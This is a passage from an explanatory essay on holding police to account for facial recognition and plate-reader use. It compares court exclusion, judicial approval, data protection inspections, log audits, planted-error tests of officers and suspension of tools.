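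An exclusion rule would do more if it covered evidence that police obtained by using the output. Detroit's settlement already forbids police to hold a line-up without independent evidence against the suspect, and a court could exclude any identification from such a line-up. It could also exclude an identification when police can't produce the list of candidates, which would give forces a strong reason to keep one. But a guilty robber might go free because of a missing file. Judges will probably be reluctant to apply such a rule, especially in cases of violent crime.

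### Asking a judge first

A judge who must approve a search can stop it before it harms anyone. If the detectives in New Jersey had needed approval for each database, they would have had to explain why they wanted to search New York's after finding nothing in their own state's.

A judge deciding a warrant request usually hears only the police side and may never learn what the search produced. A rule could require officers to report back within 30 days with the candidates, the inquiries they made and whether they arrested anyone. A judge who sees 200 such reports could notice something a single warrant request wouldn't reveal, such as that officers had found independent evidence in only 12 cases.

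If judges spent ten minutes reviewing each of the roughly 300,000 face searches that police in England and Wales make every year, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 judges working full-time. Judges in courts with long backlogs would be tempted to approve searches in seconds, making their review as nominal as Price's. It would make more sense for judges to approve only the most intrusive searches and check a random sample of the rest.

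### Data protection authorities

A data protection authority can inspect a police force without waiting for a defendant to complain, but the inspection can come late. Czech police shut down the live facial recognition system at Prague's airport in August 2025, after the country's authority inspected it, but they had been using it illegally since 2018.

This example comes from *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, which the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) published in 2026. The report covers Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia, with Hamburg representing Germany. EDRi opposes much police surveillance, and most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024, but some of the report's strongest examples come from courts and regulators.

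All five countries let police refuse people access to their own data on broader grounds than the directive allows, according to the study. When French police refuse, the person can ask the regulator, CNIL, to check the file. But if the police object to disclosure, CNIL need only reply that it has made the necessary checks. Someone like Dolan could get the same letter whether the police had deleted a false match or kept it.

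In October 2024 CNIL found severe violations in the TAJ, a French criminal records database that police can search by face. Many people didn't know they were in it, and those who did faced a large backlog when they made requests. CNIL gave the authorities until 31 October 2026 to meet these basic duties, which is a long time.

Even a court ruling may change little. The EU's Court of Justice found that Bulgaria's routine collection of suspects' fingerprints, photographs and DNA broke the directive. It later added that police must assess whether collecting such data is strictly necessary and can't leave this to a court. As of May 2026, the Bulgarian government hadn't proposed any change to the law.

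Police in all five countries also disclose little about their AI tools. The EU's AI Act keeps information about AI in law enforcement in a non-public register, so people can't look up which tools their local force uses. EDRi wants a public register with technical details. Publishing a tool's name, purpose and test results would rarely help criminals avoid detection, though police could fairly object that some other details would.

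### Reading the logs

A police force can audit itself faster than any regulator if somebody reads its records. Craig Apple, the sheriff of Albany County, New York, told lawmakers in November 2026 that an investigator had searched for one number plate more than 4,000 times for personal reasons. His office found out because somebody called, and it now gives direct access only to supervisors, requires a case number for every search and audits more often.

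A simple program could have flagged the plate after the twentieth search. Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate readers, says its permanent logs help expose such misuse, but they can do so only if someone checks them.

Logs are much less useful for detecting reviews done in name only, because a log would show the same 40 seconds for Price whether or not she had compared the faces. An auditor has to test whether officers catch mistakes.

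### Planting mistakes

An auditor can test whether officers catch errors by giving them some outputs she knows are wrong. If she mixes 60 false face matches with 540 correct ones and the officers reject 30 of the false ones, their detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 63%. With 240 false matches, the interval would be about half as wide.

Suppose an auditor tests constables on 600 matches, 60 of them false. The constables reject 30 of the false matches and 27 of the 540 correct ones, so they override 57 outputs, or 9.5%. Constables who rejected 9.5% at random would have the same override rate but would catch only about six of the false matches. The auditor needs to include correct matches in the test because someone who rejected everything would catch all 60 false ones.

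EDPS describes a similar medical study from 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

The result depends heavily on which mistakes the auditor plants. Constables will easily reject a match with a man 30 years too old, so the planted matches should resemble real errors, like the match that led police to Williams. If 20 constables share the 60 errors, each gets only three, so the auditor learns something about the force but very little about Price. If a few careless constables account for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is also greater than the simple interval implies.

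To test how a judge uses risk scores, an auditor can plant a clerical error, such as a score calculated from another person's record, because she usually can't know that a forecast about one defendant is wrong. This tests whether the judge checks the facts behind the score, but not how well he weighs it. To test how people review a summary of evidence, she can remove an important fact and see who notices.

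Planting errors in live cases is dangerous. If constables missed half of 60 false matches, 30 innocent people could face arrest. A false sentence in a real police report could reach a jury. Auditors should use closed cases or photographs of volunteers, and make sure nobody can act on a planted output. Officers should know that such tests happen, but not when. A test on closed cases will probably overstate how well officers catch errors, because they may guess they are being tested and read more carefully than usual.

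Police chiefs may also prefer not to run the test. If a force knows that its officers miss half of all false matches, defence lawyers will ask for that figure. So the law would probably have to make the test compulsory.

### Switching a tool off

The most drastic response to a broken condition is to suspend the tool. At least 30 American cities have ended plate-reader contracts since early 2025, amid concerns about surveillance and data sharing. Such decisions depend on politics, so a harmful tool may stay in use in a city where few people object to it.

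A force could commit in advance to suspending face searches if officers caught fewer than half of the planted errors, but a result of 30 out of 60 would not show whether their true catch rate was below half. The rule should say who bears the risk of an uncertain result. For example, the force might have to show that the lower end of the interval is above 70%, which would require its officers to catch at least 49 of the 60.

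Police would object that a suspension could stop them from finding the next stolen car with a child inside. This is a good reason to suspend only the use that failed. A force could stop making arrests that begin with a face match but keep using face matching to search for missing children. Suspension does nothing for people police have already arrested, so someone has to review the old cases.

### Cases that never come to trial

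Tyler Nims, who investigates police misconduct for New York's attorney general, was asked how innocent people would find out that police had tracked their cars. He said "they would never know" unless police took some action against them. The channels for enforcing the conditions differ greatly in how much they can help such people.

| Channel | Records it needs | Does it reach cases without a trial? |
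|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the defence | List of candidates, AI drafts | Rarely, though New York's bill would include everyone police arrest |
| Exclusion of evidence | Proof of how police got the evidence | No, except as a bargaining point before a plea |
| Approval by a judge | The application and a report on the result | Yes, if the search needs approval |
| Data protection authority | Search logs and internal policies | Yes, if it inspects without waiting for complaints |
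| Internal audit | Search logs, case files and planted errors | Yes |
| Suspension | Audit results or proof of a breach | Yes, but only future cases |

An auditor who wants to find people like Dolan should start with arrests that followed a face match and ended in release without charge. Some of those people will be guilty, but wrongful arrests are probably more common among them than among people who were convicted. The auditor could draw 100 of these files and look for the independent evidence that officers should have recorded before each arrest. In Dolan's file, the auditor would find only two photographs and a form. The force should then have to tell him what the auditor found while he still has time to sue.
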